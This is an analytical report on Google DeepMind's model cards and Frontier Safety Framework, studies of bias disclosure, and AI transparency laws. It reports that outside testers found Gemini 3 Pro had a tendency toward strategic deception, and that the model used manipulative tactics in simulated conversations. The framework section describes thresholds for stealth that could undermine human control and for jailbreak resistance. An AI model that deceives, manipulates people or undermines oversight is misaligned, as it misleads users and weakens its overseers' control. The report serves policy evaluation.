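Google's reporting on severe risks has become more detailed. For example, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reports that experts got modestly more help from the model than from the web. Some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every step of the two scenarios they tested. That triggered an early warning, but Google judged that the model was below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to guide it closely.

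Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in Google's next generation, followed in the autumn. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced it on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and Google made it generally available on October 13. The model card and a blog post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), have the same date. Most of the detail on severe risks is in a separate report of more than 90 pages, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

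Google then released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users on October 28, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. In early November, DeepMind's list had no card for the model, although the list already included an entry dated November 5. A release to selected users reaches fewer people than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, so the case for an immediate public card is weaker. It still leaves open the British lawmakers' question about when a model counts as deployed.

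### How much developers report about bias

In the broadest study so far, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and compared them with 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

They scored each source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it didn't evaluate, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result detailed enough to show how the developer got it. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and gave identical scores on 85% of them.

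Of the 186 developer reports, 125 (67%) did not cover bias. Unequal performance, the category closest to a model card's results by group, was missing from 65%. The share without results by group may be higher, because a test of how well a model works in different languages can count as covering unequal performance.

The averages for five well-known developers were:

| Developer | Reports | Bias | Unequal performance | Sensitive content |
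|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Google did best of the five, but these averages cover years of releases, not just recent ones, and include technical reports as well as model cards. They exclude the Gemini 3 Pro card, which came out after the researchers had finished collecting reports. That card never mentions bias, so on its own it would presumably score 0.

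Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. They publish averages by quarter, some of which cover only a few models. Combining them by year, weighted by the number of models, gives a steadier picture:

| Year of release | Models | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 |

The biggest fall was between 2023 and 2024. In the last quarter of the study, the average rose to 1.09 for 11 models, from 0.32 for 22 models the quarter before. That is too few models to show that the decline has reversed.

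The yearly averages could also have fallen simply because new developers that report little entered the market. Declines within individual companies are better evidence that established developers now disclose less. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, its 2022 language model, and for the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

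Outsiders' evaluations were far more detailed, averaging 2.64 across all subjects, compared with 0.77 for developers. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject, so nearly all of those studies covered it, while a developer's report got a 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a thorough description of a badly designed bias test could still get a 3.

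Outsiders can make up for some of what developers leave out, for example by testing a released model for stereotypes. But they can't find out how much a company paid its data labelers unless it tells them, and only 8% of developer reports contained anything about that kind of work.

### Why bias gets less attention than harmful content

Some of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed in September 2025 gave technical reasons. One said that bias depends heavily on context and that there were no evaluations for it. This overstates the problem, since BBQ and dozens of other tests exist, but scores on short tests often don't predict how a model behaves in realistic tasks.

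An employee of a for-profit developer said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The employee also said that evaluations often take place only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulators.

Developers covered sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, most consistently. Interviewees explained that it is easier to define and that companies worry about their reputations. A screenshot of one offensive answer can embarrass a company, but nobody can tell from a single conversation that a model gives slightly worse advice to one group. That would help explain why Google's cards have five scores for content safety and tone but none for groups.

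Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers did not name the companies. But the explanations fit the reports, in which developers wrote least about subjects that could embarrass them or that lacked agreed methods, and most about subjects they already had a commercial reason to test.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose in any public document, not just in cards. Each company can get up to 100 points, one for each piece of information it discloses. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Two people separately scored each company on every point and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

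The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Google fell from 47 to 41. Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

The drop in the average is a poor measure of how much companies changed, because the researchers rewrote most of the index. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were altered and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, however general, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

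The group of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and averaged only about 22 points. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points overall. Even those nine were scored on different questions each year, so Google's loss of six points doesn't show that it disclosed less.

There is some direct evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its model's energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Google was among those that still did.

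Google, which was scored on Gemini 2.5, got most of its points for practical information for users and business customers. It got seven of the eight points for how it releases models and all five for safeguards that its customers can apply. It got none of the four for information about the model itself, such as its size, and one of the five for risks, where Anthropic and OpenAI got three each. Only four companies got the risk point for publishing the results of risk tests at the same time as the model, and Google was not one of them.

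Model cards differ in how much they report about environmental impact. The "Implementation and Sustainability" section of the Gemini 3 Pro card describes Google's chips as efficient but gives no figures for energy or emissions. Meta's card for Llama 4 estimates that training caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. It also gives a figure of zero, because Meta matches its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy.

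The index is less useful for tracking bias than it used to be. Earlier editions had separate questions about testing for unintentional harms, such as bias, and for malicious uses. The 2025 edition merged these into one set of questions about risk, so a company can earn those points with tests for cyberattacks and weapons. Wan and colleagues had good reasons to simplify, since developers classify risks in different ways, but a company can now get a high score without publishing anything about fairness.

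Public documents may also become less important to companies as they share more information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviewed 13 organisations, found uneven progress in documenting the effects of their models. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosures. A regulator may learn more from these than from an eight-page card, but people affected by a model's errors would not see the information.

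## DeepMind's framework for catastrophic risk

The severe-risk results on the last page of the Gemini 3 Pro model card come from tests under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which the company also uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

### Why test for dangerous abilities in advance?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that a developer that waits for complaints would learn about the most serious dangers too late. Google could correct its photo service after users complained about the "gorillas" label, but nobody can undo an engineered epidemic. The paper, led by DeepMind with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, concerned damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

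A list of intended uses does little to protect against such damage, because general-purpose models often pick up abilities that nobody planned. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test both what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and what it tends to do when it has the chance. They recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

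This rule bases the decision mostly on the model's abilities, which are easier to test than the intentions of future users. But the tests provide only indirect evidence. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that the damage also depends on conditions outside the model, that testers could miss an ability, and that a model might behave differently during a test.

### Four versions in two years

Google was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions:

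- Version 1.0, May 17, 2024. The first critical capability levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.
- Version 2.0, February 4, 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommendations on how securely to store models that reach each level. This version also dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developers did not intend, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.
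- Version 3.0, September 22, 2025. Google added a level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large rollouts inside the company, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google DeepMind (2025) also narrowed the definitions of its critical levels to focus on the most serious threats.
- Version 3.1, April 17, 2026. Google added a lower tier of thresholds, strengthened its security recommendations and merged misalignment with machine-learning research.

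Version 3.1 was still the newest on September 23, 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*.

### What the levels mean

Google sets each critical capability level (CCL) at the smallest set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report of October 2026 also refers to Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines as lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The response to a model that reaches a TCL is meant to be proportionate to the smaller risk.

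Version 3.1 has five CCLs and two TCLs:

| Domain | Critical level (CCL) | Tracked level (TCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Helps the same attackers enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cybersecurity | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | None |
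| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm at a severe scale | None |
| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control |

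For the misuse domains, Google compares what people could do with a model's help to what they could do without any generative AI. A model that only repeats what an attacker could easily find in a library therefore gives little additional help.

In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, welcomed the new tier because it prompts action before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer also found it hard to tell the two weapons thresholds apart. They differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the framework doesn't explain the boundary between them.

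### From threat model to release

Google's process has six main steps:

1. Choose the risk domains. Researchers look for areas where severe harm seems most likely, using their own studies and outside work.
2. Model the threats. Specialists work out how an attack or accident would unfold and where a model could make a difference.
3. Test the model. Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version is much more capable. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since real attackers could do the same.
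4. Check the alert threshold. This is an early warning, set so that it should go off before a model reaches the critical level. Specialists then study how close the model is and plan a response.
5. Decide whether the model has reached a critical or tracked level.
6. Decide on safeguards and release. If the model has reached neither kind of level, Google considers the risk acceptable. If it has reached one, Google adds safeguards and estimates the risk that remains.

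An alert does not always lead to new safeguards. If the specialists conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, they can move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative, but it also means they can move the threshold after a model has crossed it.

For a model at a critical level, the developers must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the model is released outside Google. In the research and misalignment domain, the same requirements apply to high-risk uses inside Google, because a model that undermines human control could do damage without being released.

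The safeguards can include training the model to refuse, checking who its users are, and blocking accounts. To judge whether these are enough, Google considers how well they work, how many people will get access, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what competitors have released. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. That may be true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, their safeguards only have to match those of the least careful one.

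The framework also covers theft, because someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. For the three misuse domains, it recommends level 2 plus extra measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but argues that this wouldn't do much good unless the whole industry adopted it.

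### Cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes in detail how the company applied these steps to cybersecurity. To model the threat, researchers studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on national infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers estimated how much of it AI could automate.

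The cost of each phase of an attack shows which AI abilities to worry about. Suppose an attack costs $500,000, of which $300,000 goes on finding and exploiting a weakness. A model that did two-thirds of that phase almost for free would cut the total to about $300,000. If it did two-thirds of a $20,000 phase instead, the attacker would save only about $13,000.

Google then tested four skills that such attacks require: finding information about a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. An older set of 50 challenges covers single tasks, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, and Google concentrated on the 12 hardest. It had also commissioned 13 newer challenges because it expected the older ones to become too easy for models. The newer challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to scout a network, break in, explore and break in again.

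Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records, concluded the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and counted them. The result was above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached.

The model completed none of the 13 newer challenges, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Cybersecurity experts make this judgment by reviewing the results, without a fixed passing score. Outside testers also found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones, which supports Google's conclusion.

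A score of zero can still be misleading, because a model that gets through most of an attack and fails at the end scores the same as one that fails at the start. The scoring rule can also make progress look sudden. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded. Imagine an attack with four stages, each of which a model gets past one time in ten. It would complete the attack about once in 10,000 attempts, so even with 200 attempts it would have only a 2% chance of solving the challenge. If it got past each stage three times in ten, that chance would be about 80%. (This assumes that the stages are independent, which real ones may not be.)

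### Gemini 4 Argon

Eleven months later, in October 2026, Google could not give the same assurance about Gemini 4 Argon, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached levels set out in its framework.

This is weaker than finding that the model had definitely reached them. Google builds in a safety margin for flaws in its tests and threat models, and it applies safeguards if the evidence leaves the question open. It had done so in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, when it initially could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for weapons. Later analysis convinced it that the model had not.

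The most visible change with Argon was who got access first. On September 30, Google announced that it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were selected cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

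These defenders got the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit, so a filter that stops attackers can also hinder defenders. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. The arrangement fits the framework, under which a small, private release counts as less risky than a public one.

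The defenders had a 13-day head start over the general public, which is not long for an organisation that has to find a flaw, then write, test and install a patch.

For the public release, Google relied more on safeguards than on restricting access. Its Argon safety report assesses whether the safeguards cover dangerous requests about cybersecurity and weapons, and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

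### Testing the other domains

A model's ability to help with weapons is harder to test than its ability to help with cyberattacks, because nobody can safely let it attempt a real attack with a weapon. Google asks its models multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, and has experts try to extract help with each stage of an imagined attack. The experts compare the answers with what they could find on the web. Gemini 3 Pro would mainly have saved an attacker time. Its answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need.

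Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, because knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee being able to do the laboratory work. The trial tested whether novices did better at laboratory tasks with language models than with the internet alone. It used an earlier Gemini model, but it tested practical ability much more directly than a quiz does.

For manipulation, Google ran its own experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a topic, and others read flashcards with arguments for or against it. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people were willing to donate money or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but it was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed well below the alert threshold.

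In a separate test with simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help someone reach a decision. Google promised to keep monitoring this. The result did not bring the model closer to the critical level, which depends on how well manipulation works and on harm at a severe scale, though someone manipulated by a chatbot might well consider that harmful in itself.

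Google tested models' AI research skills with five tasks that would each take a human engineer several hours. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled its predecessors' scores on two of them but remained far below the alert threshold. Google can also check whether its own research is speeding up, since it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. In its assessment of Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

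The misalignment results show how much the framework depends on how capable a model is. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at avoiding notice and understanding its own situation. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophe, but it becomes weaker as models improve, and it does not help a user whom the model has misled about its work.

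### DeepMind's research on present harms

DeepMind also studied the harms that concerned the Ethical AI team. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
- leaks of private or dangerous information;
- misinformation;
- malicious uses;
- harms from the way people interact with chatbots, such as trusting them too much;
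- effects on jobs, access to technology and the environment.

The paper came out nine months after "Stochastic Parrots" and covered many of the same problems, including stereotypes and energy use. One of the 21 risks it listed was that a model would work less well for some languages and social groups. Disaggregated evaluation measures such differences.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) then proposed that developers test for such harms in three layers. For misinformation, a developer would first test how often the model produces false statements, then study whether people believe them, and finally look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in reliable sources. Most existing tests covered only the first layer. Social scientists had raised a similar objection to fairness metrics.

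In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from testing Google DeepMind's own models. They argued that established and emerging harms need many of the same methods and institutions, and that the researchers who study them should stop working separately. The manipulation study, for example, uses experiments with ordinary people to assess a severe risk.

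The two traditions therefore differ in emphasis, which has practical consequences. Google has published the levels at which a severe risk triggers a formal decision about release, but it did not publish the bias thresholds for its Gemma models. The framework leaves less severe harms to the company's other safety practices.

### Who judges the thresholds?

The most common complaint about the framework is that Google sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. The GovAI reviewer thought version 3.1 was an improvement but still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google says it will involve external experts where needed, but doesn't specify when that would be, what role they would have or what information they would receive.

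The reviewer also criticised the new governance section, a single paragraph that mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google's 2026 progress report provides some of this information by describing the forum at Google DeepMind that approves new models.

The weapons results for Gemini 3 Pro show why an outsider can't easily tell whether a new risk threshold is better or just more convenient for Google. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro scored better on some biology questions but did not reach the threshold, because Google had changed its framework in between. Google says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm, while the old one focused mainly on what a model could do. This may well be a better way to assess risk, and Google kept its safeguards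 in place as a precaution.

In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Google's former Responsible Innovation group had belonged to the same division.

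When British lawmakers criticised its reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind replied that outsiders also test its models, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The reply did not address who sets the framework's thresholds.

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says that independent specialists chose their own methods and that their findings informed the decision on each critical level. It also acknowledges in the framework that assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

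Outside tests make it harder for Google to miss or hide a dangerous ability, but they are a weaker check on its thresholds, because Google chooses the testers, compares their findings with its own and makes the final decision. The testers, who are not named in the results, worked on an earlier version of the model that Google considered similar enough. However, Google has said that Argon, a flagship model, may have crossed a threshold. This is evidence that it has not set its thresholds out of reach, because such a statement is awkward for a company that wants to sell the model.

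The GovAI reviewer would like firmer commitments about when Google will seek outside input. Anthropic, for example, has said it will get external reviews of its risk reports under certain conditions.

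## Promises and laws that require these documents

Model cards, internal audits and safety frameworks began as voluntary practices. Since July 2023, companies have made two sets of public promises about such documents, and the EU, three American states and the US government's budget office have adopted rules about them.

| Instrument | Who reports | What and when | Penalty | Fairness or severe risk? |
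|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first | Public report on each major new model | None | Both |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Public safety framework by February 2025 | None | Severe risk |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of these models | Documentation for regulators and business customers, since August 2025 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Severe risk for the most capable models; a little on biased data |
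| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit | Documentation and instructions, from December 2027 or 2028 | Same maximum | Fairness, along with safety and other rights |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Public report by the day of release, since January 2026; large developers also publish a framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Severe risk |
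| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Severe risk |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Much the same from January 2027; framework and yearly audit from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Severe risk |
| US procurement memo, December 2025 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Model, system or data cards when an agency buys | Possible loss of the contract | Accuracy and political bias |

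### The White House and Seoul promises

According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on July 21, 2023. The sixth of their eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish a report with each significant new model. The report should cover safety tests (including tests for dangerous capabilities), the model's significant limitations, and "societal risks such as fairness and bias". No other instrument in the table calls for developers to publish information about both safety tests and societal risks for the same model.

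The promise applies only to models more powerful than the best ones at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether that threshold stays at the level of July 2023 or rises with each new model. A fixed threshold would cover almost every flagship model since then, while a rising one would let a company release the world's second-best model without publishing anything.

The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their commitments. EPIC wanted enforceable rules instead.

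The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. US state laws now cover reporting on severe risks but not on fairness, so no American law has replaced the fairness part of the promise. Gemini 3 Pro's model card alone doesn't appear to fulfill that part, since it never mentions bias. Google could argue that its tests for hate speech and other harmful content count as a discussion of societal risks.

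Sixteen companies, including Google, made the second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris that month. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

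The Seoul promise to report each model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses is worded almost the same as the White House version, but it leaves out fairness and bias. The companies still promised to research societal risks.

Google published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, so the deadline can't be the reason Google wrote it, though the approaching summit may be. The deadline probably mattered more to Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all published their first frameworks in February 2025.

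### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

In addition to the public summary of training content, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to produce two documents that do not have to be public. One is technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office and national regulators can ask to see. The other is information for companies that build products with the model.

The regulators' version covers much of what developers leave out of their public cards, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. It also describes how the developer checked its training data for biases. But the Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to report results for different groups of people.

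Developers have further obligations if their model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of open-source models don't have to produce the two documents unless their model poses systemic risk.

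In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. It has three chapters:

- Transparency, for all general-purpose models. It includes a form for the information that regulators and business customers need. The form resembles a model card, but developers don't have to publish it.
- Copyright, also for all general-purpose models.
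- Safety and security, only for models with systemic risk. Developers write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

Developers who follow the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Widespread discrimination by a popular model could count, but only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk. The transparency form covers bias mainly as a property of training data. A developer can therefore complete both chapters without measuring whether its model works worse for some groups.

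Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect the week before, also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

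### The delayed rules for high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties on bias are in its rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a product for screening CVs has to follow these rules, but a chatbot is not high-risk just because someone could ask it about a job applicant.

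The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and the instructions for customers must include performance for those groups "when appropriate". These requirements are the closest any of these laws comes to the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in every model card, but they don't explicitly require intersectional results.

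These rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply in 2028. Providers of hiring software therefore have 16 more months before they must document how well it works for each group.

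The same amendments make some of this testing easier. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, but a developer may need that data to compare error rates between groups. Orrick notes that the AI Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help developers fill gaps like the missing results by race in the smile detector's card, but until the high-risk rules apply, it helps only those who choose to look for bias.

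### California, New York and Illinois

A model card or system card can serve as the report that California's SB 53 requires. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has annual revenue above $500 million.

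By the day it releases a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish:

- its website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A developer complies if it puts all this in a larger document, "including a system card or model card".

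The basic list covers only parts of model details and intended use, two of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A card with no error rates, test data or discussion of ethics could meet the requirement.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If a language model unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants over a year, the harm would not meet this definition.

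SB 53 makes some parts of a model card more trustworthy by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no similar ban for statements about fairness, but a company that lied about its error rates might still break other laws, such as consumer protection laws.

Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks. This makes a specific promise riskier for a company than a vague one, because a court can more easily tell when the company has broken it. However, developers can change a framework at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small for the largest developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report,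 but the law's fines apply only to large ones.

SB 53 partly answers the question that British lawmakers raised after Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Publicly releasing a model above the computing threshold three weeks before publishing its report would probably break the law. A company could call the release experimental and argue that users were evaluating the model, but that argument would be hard to defend for an app with free accounts. Early access for selected users, such as the cyber defenders who received Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to classify.

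Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same clause about model cards as California's law. The main differences are that New York sets higher fines for repeat violations and requires serious safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Abdullahi noted in *RAISE Act* that an earlier version left bias to future legislation, and the final version doesn't address it either.

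The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The developer pays for the audit, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

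This audit is stronger than an internal one that a company can keep private, but a good result could still be uninformative. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, and the company chooses the thresholds in it, so a developer with very lenient thresholds could pass easily. The law also doesn't require the auditor to compare error rates between groups.

Illinois also requires machine-readable risk summaries, to make companies' claims easier to verify. Researchers who study model cards have struggled with inconsistent headings, so the format could help them compare developers.

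Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. That standard covers severe risks but not fairness.

### What "unbiased" means in the federal memo

The US budget office's memo does ask for model cards. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies to request four things from companies that want to sell them language models:

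- a policy on acceptable use;
- "Model, System, and/or Data Cards";
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the government's principles.

The first principle, "truth-seeking," means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," means that it should be nonpartisan and that developers should not deliberately build political judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Bias in this memo therefore means a departure from accuracy or political neutrality, whereas the Ethical AI team mostly used the word for differences in how a system treats groups of people.

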